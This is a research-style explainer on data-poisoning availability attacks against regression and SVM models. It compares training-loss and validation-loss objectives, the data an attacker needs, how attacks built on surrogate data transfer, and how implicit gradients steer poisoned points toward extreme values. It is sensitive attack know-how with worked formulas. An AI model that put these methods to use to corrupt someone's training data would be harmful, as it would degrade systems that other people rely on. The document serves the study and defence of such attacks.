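# Training loss or held-out validation loss: what a data-poisoning attacker should maximise

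## What is a poisoning attacker trying to maximise?

In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model performs badly or misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. Researchers call the party who trains and uses the model the defender. Many systems are open to this attack because they learn from data that strangers supply. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets its users confirm or dispute the result. A malicious user can dispute correct results, which adds wrong labels to the data used in the service's later training.

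*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants to go wrong. A targeted attack makes the model get particular inputs wrong and leaves the rest of its behaviour intact. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a pattern that the attacker can later add to an input. An availability attack raises the model's error on inputs in general until the model is of little use. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) liken this last type to a denial-of-service attack, the kind that floods a website so that ordinary visitors cannot get in.

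A targeted attacker can often check whether the model gets the chosen input wrong. An availability attacker has a harder time measuring success, because the damage is spread over inputs that mostly do not exist yet. This attacker needs a score for damage, and choosing one requires some knowledge of how training produces a model from data.

### Fitting a model

Suppose a defender wants to predict some quantity between 0 and 1 and has four past responses, that is, four recorded values of it: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The model could hardly be simpler. It predicts one number, w, for every case. To choose w the defender needs a loss, a function that turns the gap between a prediction and the true response into a penalty. A common choice is the square of the gap. For any prediction w, the average squared loss over the four responses works out as

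0.0325 + (w − 0.45)²

where 0.45 is the mean of the responses and 0.0325 their variance. The best fit is therefore w = 0.45. Even there a loss of 0.0325 remains, since no single number can match four different responses.

Practical models have more numbers to choose. In linear regression the prediction is f(x) = w·x + b, where x is a list of features (such as a patient's age and weight), w holds a weight for each feature, and b is a constant. A classifier outputs a class instead of a quantity and needs a different loss. The support vector machine (SVM), which in its basic form separates two classes with a straight boundary, uses the hinge loss. The hinge loss on an example is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is −1 for one class and +1 for the other. It is zero when f(x) has the same sign as y and a magnitude of at least 1. Otherwise it is positive, and it grows linearly as f(x) moves further in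 the wrong direction.

Defenders often add a regularisation term, λΩ(w), to the average loss. Ω measures how large the weights are, and λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised. Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights as Ω, and LASSO uses the sum of their absolute values. The term is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model with many weights fits random quirks of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. It also makes the model fit the training data slightly less well. With a penalty of 0.1w², for instance, the best prediction for the four responses drops from 0.45 to about 0.41.

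Overfitting can make a model's training loss lower than its loss on new examples, so practitioners set other examples aside to measure its quality. They use a validation set to make decisions such as the value of λ, but not to fit the weights. They use a test set only after making those decisions. In poisoning research, the attacker measures error on the validation set while choosing the bad examples, and the researcher then uses the test set to measure how well the finished attack worked.

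### An optimisation inside an optimisation

The defender has n clean training examples, the attacker adds p poisoned points, and the defender trains on all n + p of them, the contaminated training set. The poisoning rate is p/(n + p). In the running example, n is 4 and the attacker may add one response anywhere between 0 and 1, so p is 1 and the rate is 20%. This is high for the field. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) remarks that earlier work rarely considered rates above 20%. The limit on the range also matters. Without it, the attacker could move the mean as far as they liked with a single point, for example by submitting a response of one million.

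Researchers write the attacker's task as a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation whose score depends on the solution of another optimisation:

- **Outer level:** choose the poisoned points D_p to maximise W(θ_p).
- **Inner level:** θ_p minimises the training loss L over D_tr ∪ D_p.

D_tr is the clean training data, and θ_p is the set of parameters learned in training (in linear regression, w and b). L is the defender's training loss, including any regularisation term, and W is the attacker's measure of damage. The inner level is the defender's normal training run on data that includes the poisoned points. The attacker simulates that run, computes W, adjusts the poisoned points and simulates the run again.

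This problem is hard because its two levels are linked. A poisoned point does harm by changing the fitted model, so the attacker can't tell how much moving the point would help without working out how the fit would change. Cinà and colleagues also point out that the levels conflict, since the inner one minimises a loss and the outer one maximises a loss, both on data from the same distribution. In the four-response example without regularisation, the inner solution is easy to compute because it is the mean of five numbers, but for most models finding it means retraining.

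### Why every score is a stand-in

The formulation leaves W open. The obvious choice is the error on future data, since this is what the attacker wants to increase. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an optimal attack as one that maximises the risk of the trained classifier, which is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same source as the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues use the expected loss on a fresh example instead.

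Nobody can observe either quantity for a real source of data, because that would take every example the source might ever produce. Suya and colleagues estimate the risk on fresh test examples, and an attacker also has to estimate it from whatever examples are at hand. Any W computed from a finite collection of examples is therefore a proxy for what the attacker wants, and it can be a good or bad one.

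With classifiers, the attacker often makes a second substitution, maximising a loss instead of the error rate. The error rate is a count of mistakes, so it changes only in jumps. If the attacker shifts a poisoned point slightly, probably no prediction flips, and the attacker doesn't learn whether the shift helped. A loss such as the hinge loss usually responds to small shifts. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) compares the two measures on a toy problem with two features. It places one poisoned point at each position in a square, retrains the SVM each time, and maps both the hinge loss and the error rate. The hinge loss approximated the error rate well, but this does not guarantee that the two agree on other problems.

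Researchers generally report the damage from a finished attack as the difference between the poisoned model and the same model trained without poison. Jagielski and colleagues use the difference in mean squared error on a test set. Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective when the rise in test error exceeds the attacker's budget, stated as a share of the clean data. The damage depends heavily on the dataset. With a budget of 3%, the strongest attacks Suya and colleagues tried raised a linear SVM's error by less than 4 percentage points on the task of telling handwritten 6s from 9s, and by more than 30 points on the Enron email dataset.

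### Three candidates for W

The literature contains three main formulas for the score. All of them evaluate the poisoned model, written f below, and they differ mainly in the examples they evaluate it on. The table uses squared loss throughout to make them easier to compare.

| Score | Formula | Examples in the sum | Regularisation term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation objective, W_val | (1/m) Σ (f(x) − y)² | The m validation examples | No |
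| Clean-training objective, W_tr | (1/n) Σ (f(x) − y)² + λΩ(w) | The n clean training examples, without the poisoned points | Yes |
| Contaminated-training objective | (1/n) Σ (f(x) − y)² | The n clean training examples and the p poisoned points | No; a cap on the size of the weights does its job |

W_val omits the regularisation term, which makes sense if it is meant to represent future error. The penalty is there to help training, and the model's mistakes harm the people who rely on it regardless of how large its weights are.

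W_tr measures the attacker's damage as the defender's training loss with the poisoned points left out of the sum. Those points still affect the model, since the defender trains on them. In the running example, without regularisation, W_tr is 0.0325 before any attack. This is its minimum, because no other prediction fits the four clean responses better than their mean.

The contaminated-training objective in this form comes from Steinhardt and colleagues, who used it to bound the damage any attacker could do. They divide by n even though the sum has n + p terms, and they keep the weights within a fixed radius instead of adding a penalty. The attacker maximises this objective and the defender minimises it. W_tr and the contaminated-training objective can both be called "training loss", so a reader who sees that phrase in a poisoning paper has to check whether the sum includes the poisoned points.

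### Where the scores came from

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, whom Cinà and colleagues credit with the pioneering work on bilevel attacks, had the attacker maximise validation loss. The attacker draws a validation set from the same source as the training data, then moves one poisoned point to raise the SVM's hinge loss on that set. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images, 500 validation images and roughly 2,000 test images per digit. The poisoned point began as a copy of an ordinary image with its label flipped. The attack then altered its pixels step by step, so that a mislabelled 7 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1.

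In illustrative runs on a very small training set, where one image has an unusually large influence, a single poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. In repeated experiments on many random samples, the error rose steadily as more poisoned points were added, but it varied a good deal from run to run.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, stated the problem in a form that covers many goals besides general damage. Their attacker minimises the sum of the attacker risk, which is low when the trained model is the way the attacker wants it, and the attacker effort, which grows with the amount of tampering. One experiment uses the yearly numbers of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000, which a fitted line shows declining by about 0.1 days a year. The fictitious attacker wants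 to hide the warming trend and edits the yearly figures as little as possible until the line no longer slopes down. An availability attack is the special case in which the attacker risk is −W and a fixed budget of poisoned points replaces the effort term.

Mei and Zhu also explain why the early work stayed with simple models. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for solving all of them is known. But when the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the attacker can replace the inner problem with the equations that hold at its minimum. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, note that the early attacks all needed an exact solution of the inner problem. No exact solution is available for neural networks, so Muñoz-González and colleagues used an approximation that traces the steps of training backwards.

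Xiao, Biggio and colleagues introduced the regularised training loss as an attacker's objective in 2015, the same year as Mei and Zhu's framework. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* used it against LASSO, ridge regression and a hybrid of the two, leaving the poisoned points out of the attacker's sum. Three years later, Jagielski and colleagues treated validation loss (W_val) and training loss (W_tr) as interchangeable objectives in one framework for linear regression, and tested both. They say that earlier work usually used validation loss and that only Xiao and colleagues had used training loss. This seems a fair description of availability attacks, but it slightly oversimplifies the history, because Mei and Zhu's attacks on SVMs and logistic regression scored the model by its distance from a set of target weights.

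Both scores remain in use. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives maximising validation loss as the general form of a bilevel attack, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses it to test a new optimisation method. So does *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), where an attacker alters the responses of 100 training examples by at most 3% of their overall magnitude. This more than doubles the validation error from its clean value of 8.48, and the paper reports test error separately to check that the harm extends beyond the examples the attacker optimised against. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) instead maximises the clean training loss, and it finds the exact maximum, whereas many earlier attacks found only a good local one.

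## What data must the attacker hold for each objective?

An attacker who optimises poisoned points needs data to simulate the defender's training and to score the resulting model. For both W_tr and W_val, the simulation requires clean examples to train on alongside the poisoned points. W_tr is computed on those same clean examples, so scoring needs no further data, whereas W_val requires m more labelled examples that the simulated model did not train on.

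An attacker can use either score, W_tr or W_val, with the defender's own data or with surrogate data collected from a similar source. In both cases, W_val needs more examples than W_tr.

That saving is the main argument for W_tr. According to Jagielski and colleagues, scoring on the training data was meant to spare the attacker from collecting an additional set of points. Xiao and colleagues themselves present the score as a way to estimate classification error. They leave the poisoned points out of the sum because these will not be part of the test data. The attacker therefore gains nothing if the model gets them wrong.

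The value of the saving depends on the price of labels. Xiao and colleagues note that accurate labels can be expensive and slow to obtain, for instance for malware samples from the internet, and an attacker who wants a validation set would face the same expense. Published experiments tend not to reflect this expense. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 100 training and 400 validation examples in their spam and malware tests, while Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used 500 and 1,000 for handwritten digits. Both groups drew their examples from existing labelled datasets, so they didn't have to pay for labels even though their validation sets were larger than their training sets.

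### What the attacker knows

Papers on poisoning usually set out what the attacker knows. Xiao and colleagues list the training data, the way the system turns each sample into features, and the learning algorithm. Muñoz-González and colleagues add the parameters learned in training. An attacker who knows everything on the list has "perfect knowledge", which other papers call a white-box setting. Few real attackers would know so much, but researchers assume this knowledge to estimate the worst damage an attack could do. The assumption is still common. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker the training data, features, model and training objective, and calls this a worst case. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) adds the parameter values at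 every training iteration.

An attacker who knows the defender's training perfectly, including all n examples, still needs a separate validation set. Holding some of those examples out for validation would make the simulated training differ from the real one, while scoring on examples left in the simulation just gives W_tr again, without the regularisation term. The attacker therefore has to find fresh examples, and the attack of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scores on a separate clean set.

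An attacker without the training data has to use surrogate data instead. For a malware detector, this might come from honeypots, machines deliberately left vulnerable to attract malicious software. The attacker optimises the poisoned points against a model trained on the surrogate examples, then submits them to the defender, whose model will have somewhat different weights. Here W_tr is the loss on the surrogate examples, not on the defender's training data.

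In the four-response example, surrogate data can lead the attacker to the wrong choice. The defender's mean is 0.45, and the attacker may add one response between 0 and 1. Adding 1 moves the mean to 0.56 and raises W_tr from 0.0325 to 0.0446. Adding 0 moves the mean to 0.36 and raises W_tr only to 0.0406. An attacker who can't see the defender's responses might instead have collected 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, with mean 0.55. On that data, adding 0 raises W_tr more, so the attacker submits 0 and achieves only two thirds of the possible increase in the defender's W_tr. But the surrogate data doesn't have to match closely. If both means fall on the same side of 0.5, the attacker picks the same response from either set and loses nothing.

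Papers use "black-box" for different levels of attacker knowledge. In Jagielski and colleagues, the black-box attacker knows the learning algorithm but not the training data or the trained parameters. In Demontis and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the type of classifier either, and must guess a surrogate model as well as collect surrogate data.

Some papers assume that the attacker knows the validation set the defender uses to choose λ. W_val does not require this, because any untainted sample from the same source can estimate the error on future inputs. The defender's validation examples matter only to an attacker who wants to predict how the defender will tune the model, and they might be poisoned themselves. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that a defender who splits a single dataset must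 assume that any validation split also contains poisoned examples.

| What the attacker has | Data for the simulated training | Data for W_tr | Data for W_val |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender's training data | The defender's n examples | The same n examples | Fresh examples from a similar source |
| Surrogate data only | Surrogate examples | The same surrogate examples | More surrogate examples, or some held back from the simulation |
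| The defender's training and validation sets | The defender's n examples | The same n examples | The defender's validation set, without any poisoned points |

### Splitting a fixed pool

When the attacker has a fixed pool of surrogate examples, W_val leaves fewer for training and for scoring than W_tr does. In the attack Muñoz-González and colleagues define, the attacker divides the surrogate data into two disjoint sets, trains on one and scores on the other. With W_tr the attacker can use the whole pool for both.

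Suppose a defender has 300 clean examples, and an attacker with a pool of 300 plans to add 75 poisoned points, a poisoning rate of 20%. If the attacker holds back 100 examples for validation, only 200 clean ones remain for the simulated training set. The 75 poisoned points then make up 27% of that set and influence the simulated model more than they will the real one. The attacker can correct for this by giving each clean example a weight of 1.5 in the simulated training loss. But weighting can't recover the information in the 100 missing examples, so the simulated fit is still noisier. For a model that predicts the mean, the standard error is proportional to 1/√k with k examples, so it grows by about 22% when k falls from 300 to 200.

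Holding back fewer examples for validation improves the simulation but makes the score less reliable. The average over a small validation set is noisy, so the attack may exploit the quirks of a few examples. This tradeoff mostly disappears if the pool is much larger than the defender's training set, since the attacker can simulate with 300 examples and score on the rest.

Cross-validation would partly make up for the data the attacker loses by holding out a validation set. The attacker could divide the pool into ten parts of 30 and train ten models, each on nine parts plus the poisoned points, then score each model on the part it had not seen. Every example would contribute to the score, and each model would still train on 270 clean examples. Each step of the attack would require ten training runs instead of one.

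Cross-validation can't add information that the pool lacks. If the pool comes from a source slightly different from the defender's, all ten scores share the mismatch. The final average would also be a biased measure of the damage, because the attacker chose the poisoned points to raise it. These arguments rest on the definitions of the two scores, not on experiments, and they don't establish how much the attacker loses in practice by splitting the pool.

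### How well attacks built on surrogate data work

Xiao and colleagues tested W_tr on malware detection in PDF files, with and without giving the attacker the defender's data. They collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files and described each by how often 114 keywords occurred in its structure. They capped the counts at 20 to limit the attacker. Each of five runs used 300 files for training and 5,000 for testing. The attacker with perfect knowledge optimised W_tr on the 300 training files, and the attacker with limited knowledge optimised it on a different 300.

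Adding 75 poisoned files, a poisoning rate of 20%, raised LASSO's error from about 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines LASSO and ridge, were slightly more robust. Copying random training files and flipping their labels was clearly less effective than the optimised attack. Xiao and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two levels of attacker knowledge.

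The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The surrogate set was as large as the training set and was drawn at random from the same collection, so the two differed only by chance. The attacker also knew the features and the learning algorithm. It's not clear whether the result would hold with 50 surrogate files, or with files from a different year. The experiment also used only W_tr, so it can't show whether an attacker with 300 files would have gained or lost by splitting them to compute W_val.

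Jagielski and colleagues ran a similar test on linear regression, using datasets of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices. They divided the error from a transferred attack, built on a substitute training set, by the error from the original attack, built on the defender's training set. A ratio above 1 means the transferred attack did more harm. OptP is whichever optimisation attack worked best for the dataset and model, so it sometimes uses W_tr and sometimes W_val. StatP draws points from a normal distribution with roughly the mean and covariance of the training data, then pushes their features and responses to the ends of the allowed range, without optimising either objective.

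| Dataset | Model | Objective in OptP | OptP ratio | StatP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | LASSO | W_tr | 1.092 | 0.971 |
| Warfarin | Ridge | W_tr | 1.301 | 0.927 |
| Loans | LASSO | W_val | 1.028 | 1.110 |
| Loans | Ridge | W_val | 1.100 | 0.989 |
| Houses | LASSO | W_val | 1.779 | 1.034 |
| Houses | Ridge | W_tr | 0.479 | 0.886 |

Nine of the twelve ratios are within 12% of 1, so losing access to the training data usually made little difference. (The paper's text describes transferred OptP attacks on LASSO as 3% weaker, which looks like a slip, since all three LASSO ratios are above 1.)

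Both extreme values come from OptP on the house data. That dataset has 275 features after preprocessing, and training used a third of its 1,400 records, or about 467. With fewer than two records per feature, two samples from the same source can produce quite different fits, which might make transfer erratic in either direction. This explanation is only plausible, and Jagielski and colleagues leave the exceptions to future work.

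The house data do not establish that attacks using W_val transfer better. The attack with a ratio of 1.779 used W_val and the one with 0.479 used W_tr, but the two also targeted different models and set the initial responses of their poisoned points by different rules. On the other two datasets, the ratios are higher for W_tr (1.092 and 1.301) than for W_val (1.028 and 1.100). The attacker in the test also did not have to obtain the extra data that W_val needs, because a third of the records served as the validation set and the black-box version of the attack replaces only the training set.

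An attacker who knows less can do more harm because these attacks may stop at a poor local maximum, and a simulation on other data can lead to a better one by luck. The original LASSO attack on house prices may have been stuck at a poor maximum, since its error was 0.369 at poisoning rates of 12%, 16% and 20%. Demontis and colleagues also found cases where a transferred poisoning attack beat the direct one, which they attribute to surrogate models with a smoother loss, on which the search finds better maxima. That can't fully explain the results of Jagielski and colleagues, whose two attackers simulated the same learning algorithm. Either way, an attack with perfect knowledge gives an estimate of the worst case, not a strict upper bound.

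Demontis and colleagues also offer a reason why surrogate data works as well as it does. Their attacks follow the gradient of W_val, the direction in which moving a poisoned point raises the validation loss fastest. If the surrogate model's gradient points roughly the same way as that of the defender's model, a step that helps the attack on the surrogate also helps it on the defender's model. They measured this alignment by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, on the task of telling 8s from 9s with up to 125 poisoned points, and found that it correlated with how well attacks transferred. The best surrogates generally had a level of regularisation similar to that of the defender's model, so an attacker may gain more from learning λ than from collecting more examples.

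They also examined how much the validation loss changes when the attacker draws a new surrogate training set from the same source. For poisoning, it was fairly stable with most classifiers, which fits the PDF result and suggests that splitting a large pool might not weaken the attack much. The same paper has a stronger finding for evasion, where the attacker alters inputs to a finished model: a fifth of the surrogate data was enough. This doesn't automatically apply to poisoning, because a poisoning surrogate must resemble the finished model, which is all that evasion requires, and also react to added points as the defender's training would.

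Not knowing the learning algorithm can be a bigger handicap. Muñoz-González and colleagues gave the attacker the true training set but had it simulate a different type of model from the one under attack. Poisoned points transferred well between two linear classifiers and less well from a linear classifier to a small neural network. Points built against the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

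Work from 2025 and 2026 adds less direct evidence. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that partial knowledge is more realistic than full access and, summarising earlier studies, describes transferability as generally high. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, lists poisoning with training data and poisoning with surrogate data as separate attacks. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports that its backdoor attack on an image classifier still worked when the attacker's surrogate model had a different architecture and optimiser. The experiment did not vary the data, however, and a backdoor attacker doesn't need to raise overall error.

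An attacker with little data can also choose poison points without computing a score. In experiments by Müller and colleagues, the attacker held a quarter of each of 26 datasets and did not know what kind of model the defender would train on a separate 60%. Their attack takes the examples whose responses lie nearest one end of the allowed range and moves those responses to the other end. It does not simulate training, so it needs neither W_tr nor W_val. Adding 4% of such points doubled the mean squared error of most of the seven regression models they tried. On the warfarin dataset, whose 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of the data on average, adding 2% raised the median model's absolute error from 8.49 to 11.07.

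## How does each objective steer a poisoned point?

Most attacks improve their poisoned points in small steps along the gradient of W, the direction that raises the score fastest. Xiao and colleagues move one point at a time and retrain the model before moving the next. If a step would take a point outside the allowed range, they place it at the nearest allowed position. They stop when the score stops rising.

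### The gradient, step by step

Let x_c and y_c be the features and response of the poisoned point, and θ the parameters the defender fits with that point in the training set. Neither W_tr nor W_val includes the poisoned point in its sum, so moving the point changes the score only by changing θ. The chain rule then gives the gradient as a product:

dW/dx_c = (dθ/dx_c)ᵀ ∇W(θ)

The factor dθ/dx_c is the response of the fitted parameters to the point, and ∇W(θ) is the response of the score to the parameters. (The contaminated-training objective would need an extra term, because the poisoned point appears in its sum.)

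With a convex training loss, the attacker can find dθ/dx_c without retraining the model for every tiny shift of the point. At the fitted parameters the slope of the training loss is zero, ∇L = 0, and after the shift the new fit must satisfy the same condition. Moving the point changes the slope directly, at the rate ∂∇L/∂x_c. The resulting change in θ alters the slope again, at the rate H dθ/dx_c, where H is the curvature of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. These two effects have to cancel, so

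dθ/dx_c = −H⁻¹ ∂∇L/∂x_c

This expression is called the implicit gradient because it comes from a condition on the fit rather than from a formula for the fit. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023) show in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* that it exists whenever the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Ridge regression meets this condition.

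We can check the formula on the running example, where the defender fits the mean of five responses, one of them poisoned, without regularisation. The average squared loss has curvature 2, and raising y_c changes its slope at a rate of −2/5. The formula gives dw/dy_c = 1/5, which is how fast the mean of five numbers moves when one of them changes.

For ridge regression, write N for n + p, Σ for the average of xxᵀ over the contaminated training set, μ for the average of x, and I for the identity matrix. Then

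- ∂∇L/∂x_c = (2/N) [x_c wᵀ + (f(x_c) − y_c) I] in the rows for the weights, and (2/N) wᵀ in the row for the constant b;
- H = [2Σ + λI, 2μ] in the rows for the weights, and [2μᵀ, 2] in the row for b.

Jagielski and colleagues print a version that gives λ twice the weight, relative to the data, that their definition of the loss implies, so anyone implementing the attack should derive the constants again. They also extend the method to move the response along with the features. The corresponding slope for the response is −(2/N) x_c for the weights and −2/N for b.

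None of these expressions contains W. The implicit gradient is the same whichever score the attacker maximises, and the choice changes only ∇W(θ):

| | W_tr | W_val |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in the weights w | (2/n) Σ (f(x) − y) x + λw, over the clean training data | (2/m) Σ (f(x) − y) x, over the validation set |
| Slope in the constant b | (2/n) Σ (f(x) − y), over the clean training data | (2/m) Σ (f(x) − y), over the validation set |

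Apart from the λw term, the formulas differ only in the examples they sum over, so it is easy to swap objectives in an existing attack. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) keeps the same derivation, makes what it calls a subtle change to the objective, and reports larger errors than the earlier attack on linear regression at the same poisoning rates.

In practice the attacker doesn't need to invert H, and can instead follow the general recipe that Grazzi and colleagues describe. The attacker solves Hv = ∇W(θ) for a vector v with one entry per parameter, then multiplies v by −∂∇L/∂x_c for each poisoned point. The same v works for all the points as long as θ is fixed. Müller and colleagues point out that the time to solve such a system grows with the cube of the number of parameters. This is manageable for a small linear model but a serious obstacle for neural networks,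 which a later section discusses.

Squared loss is a quadratic bowl in the parameters, and its slope at θ is its curvature times the distance from the bottom. Without regularisation, the bottom of W_tr is the clean model, and the bottom of W_val is the model the defender would have fitted to the validation set. So an attack on W_tr drives the poisoned model away from the clean fit, while an attack on W_val drives it away from the validation fit. If the poisoned model currently lies between the two fits, the objectives can produce opposite steps.

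### What happens near the clean model

The difference is greatest at the start of an attack, or when the attacker can add very few points. W_tr is the defender's own training loss on the clean data, so the clean model minimises it by definition, and its slope there is zero. W_val generally has some slope at the clean model, because a different sample has a slightly different best fit. (Regularisation adds to this slope by keeping the clean model away from the best fit, a complication for the next section.)

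To see what follows, let ε be the poisoning rate. The defender's loss on the contaminated training set is (1 − ε) W_tr + εP, where P is the average loss on the poisoned points plus the regularisation term. Let g be the slope of P at the clean model, and H the curvature of W_tr there. For small ε, the argument that gave the implicit gradient also gives the shift in the parameters:

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g

The next step is to put this shift into each score. For W_tr the slope term vanishes and only the curvature term ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ is left. For W_val the slope term dominates:

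- Change in W_tr ≈ ½ ε² gᵀH⁻¹g
- Change in W_val ≈ −ε ∇W_valᵀ H⁻¹g

The change in W_tr is positive for any nonzero g and stays the same when the shift is reversed, whereas the change in W_val switches sign. For a small poisoning rate ε, the change in W_val is proportional to ε and the change in W_tr is proportional to ε², so halving ε halves the effect on W_val but cuts the effect on W_tr to a quarter.

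The slope is zero only if the score includes the regularisation term. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) scores its attack only by the mean squared error on the clean training data, although the defender trains with a penalty. The clean model therefore doesn't quite minimise the score, so the slope at that model is small but not zero.

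Suppose the running example has no regularisation and the validation responses have a mean of 0.40, while the training mean is still 0.45. Then W_tr is 0.0325 + (w − 0.45)², and W_val is a constant plus (w − 0.40)². The table shows how each score behaves when the attacker adds one response.

| Response added | New w | Change in W_tr | Change in W_val |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.47 | +0.0004 | +0.0024 |
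| 0.35 | 0.43 | +0.0004 | −0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.56 | +0.0121 | +0.0231 |
| 0 | 0.36 | +0.0081 | −0.0009 |

W_tr rises by the same 0.0004 whether w goes up or down by 0.02, whereas W_val rises in one case and falls in the other. The formula for W_tr is exact here, even though a poisoning rate of 20% is not small, because the poisoned point's loss has the same curvature as the clean data's. For an added response of 0.55, g is −0.2 and H is 2, so the formula gives ½ × 0.2² × 0.2² / 2 = 0.0004.

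Suppose the attacker starts with a response of 0.35 and follows the gradient. On W_tr, the response moves down, away from the clean mean, until it reaches 0. On W_val, it moves up to 1. If the response starts at 0.45, the fit stays at the clean mean and the W_tr gradient is zero, so the W_tr attack never moves the response. The W_val attack also fails from any start below 0.20, because the response falls to 0, where the validation error is lower than it was before the attack.

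This doesn't show which score is closer to the error on future data, since either sample's mean could be misleading. The disagreement matters less in large attacks. In the example, the slope term in W_val outweighs the curvature term only while w is within 0.10 of the clean mean, a distance twice the gap between the two means. With more training and validation examples from the same source, that gap would shrink and the two scores would agree for all but the weakest attacks.

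### Maximising the change in predictions

Because W_tr measures distance from the clean model, an attacker who uses it is in effect trying to change the model's predictions as much as possible. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this holds exactly for linear regression without regularisation. They show that W_tr has the same gradient as the average squared difference between the poisoned and clean models' predictions on the clean training inputs.

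The reason is a property of least squares. Write f₀ for the clean model. The poisoned model's error on an example is f(x) − y, which can be split into f(x) − f₀(x), the change in the prediction, and f₀(x) − y, the error the clean model already made. Squaring and averaging over the clean training data gives the mean square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term is zero, because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every feature and sum to zero, so they cancel against any linear function of the features. The change in predictions is such a function. Therefore

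W_tr = (clean model's W_tr) + (1/n) Σ (f(x) − f₀(x))²

The attacker can't affect the first term, so maximising W_tr is the same as maximising the second term. In the running example's formula, 0.0325 + (w − 0.45)², the attacker can't change 0.0325 and so maximises (w − 0.45)².

The second term contains no responses. Jagielski and colleagues show that the attacker can replace every clean response with the clean model's prediction and still simulate the defender's poisoned fit exactly. The clean responses affect the fit only through their products with the features, and the predictions have the same products. An attacker who held the defender's inputs and the clean model but no labels could therefore run the whole attack. The saving in data described earlier was smaller, because there W_tr reused labels the attacker already had. An attacker maximising W_val still needs the validation responses,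 because the slope of W_val depends on the errors against them.

In ridge regression, if the score includes the regularisation term, W_tr rises by the mean squared change in predictions plus λ/2 times the squared change in the weights, so the attacker is still maximising a distance from the clean model. Jagielski and colleagues remark that replacing responses with predictions also leaves the poisoned fit unchanged for ridge. This is true if the predictions come from an unregularised model, but not if they come from the ridge model itself, because the penalty has shrunk them.

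### Where effective points lie

For a single poisoned point and no regularisation, the rise in W_tr has an exact formula, which follows from the standard update for adding one example to a least-squares fit:

rise in W_tr = (1/n) e² h / (1 + h)²

Here e is y_c − f₀(x_c), the gap between the poisoned response and the clean model's prediction, and h is the leverage of x_c, which measures how unusual its features are compared with those of the clean inputs. (Formally, h is zᵀA⁻¹z, where z is x_c with a 1 appended and A is the sum of zzᵀ over the clean inputs, with z formed the same way for each.) In the running example there are no features and h is 1/4, so the rise is 0.04e². With a response of 1, e is 0.55 and the rise is 0.0121, as in the table.

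The damage grows with the square of e, so the best response for given features is always at one end of the allowed range. More unusual features also increase the damage, but only until h reaches 1, where the factor h/(1 + h)² peaks. Beyond that, the fitted line already passes close to the poisoned point, and the same gap further out tilts it less. The average leverage of the clean examples is the number of parameters divided by n, so with plenty of clean data most candidate points have leverage well below 1.

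Both considerations favour extreme points, but they can conflict. Moving x_c outwards raises its leverage, but may bring the clean prediction closer to the poisoned response and so shrink e. The attacker does best with unusual features for which the clean model predicts the opposite extreme from the poisoned response. In a house-price dataset, this might be a record with the features of the cheapest homes and the highest price in the range.

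Jagielski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using approximate gradients that ignore the poisoned point's own leverage. At each step, the response moves further from the clean line, and the features move to keep pushing the fit in the direction it is already moving. Jagielski and colleagues also observed that the most effective points lay near the corners of the feature range, and they based StatP on this. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues give a more general reason to expect extreme points. The attacker is maximising a convex quadratic, which is highest at the edge of the region the attacker can reach.

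For fixed features, the parameters of a ridge or least-squares model change linearly with the poisoned response, and W_val is convex in the parameters, so W_val is also highest when the response is 0 or 1. But it may be highest at the opposite end from W_tr. In the running example, both scores are highest at 1 when the validation mean is 0.40. If that mean were above 0.46, an attacker maximising W_val would submit 0 instead.

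### Local maxima and starting points

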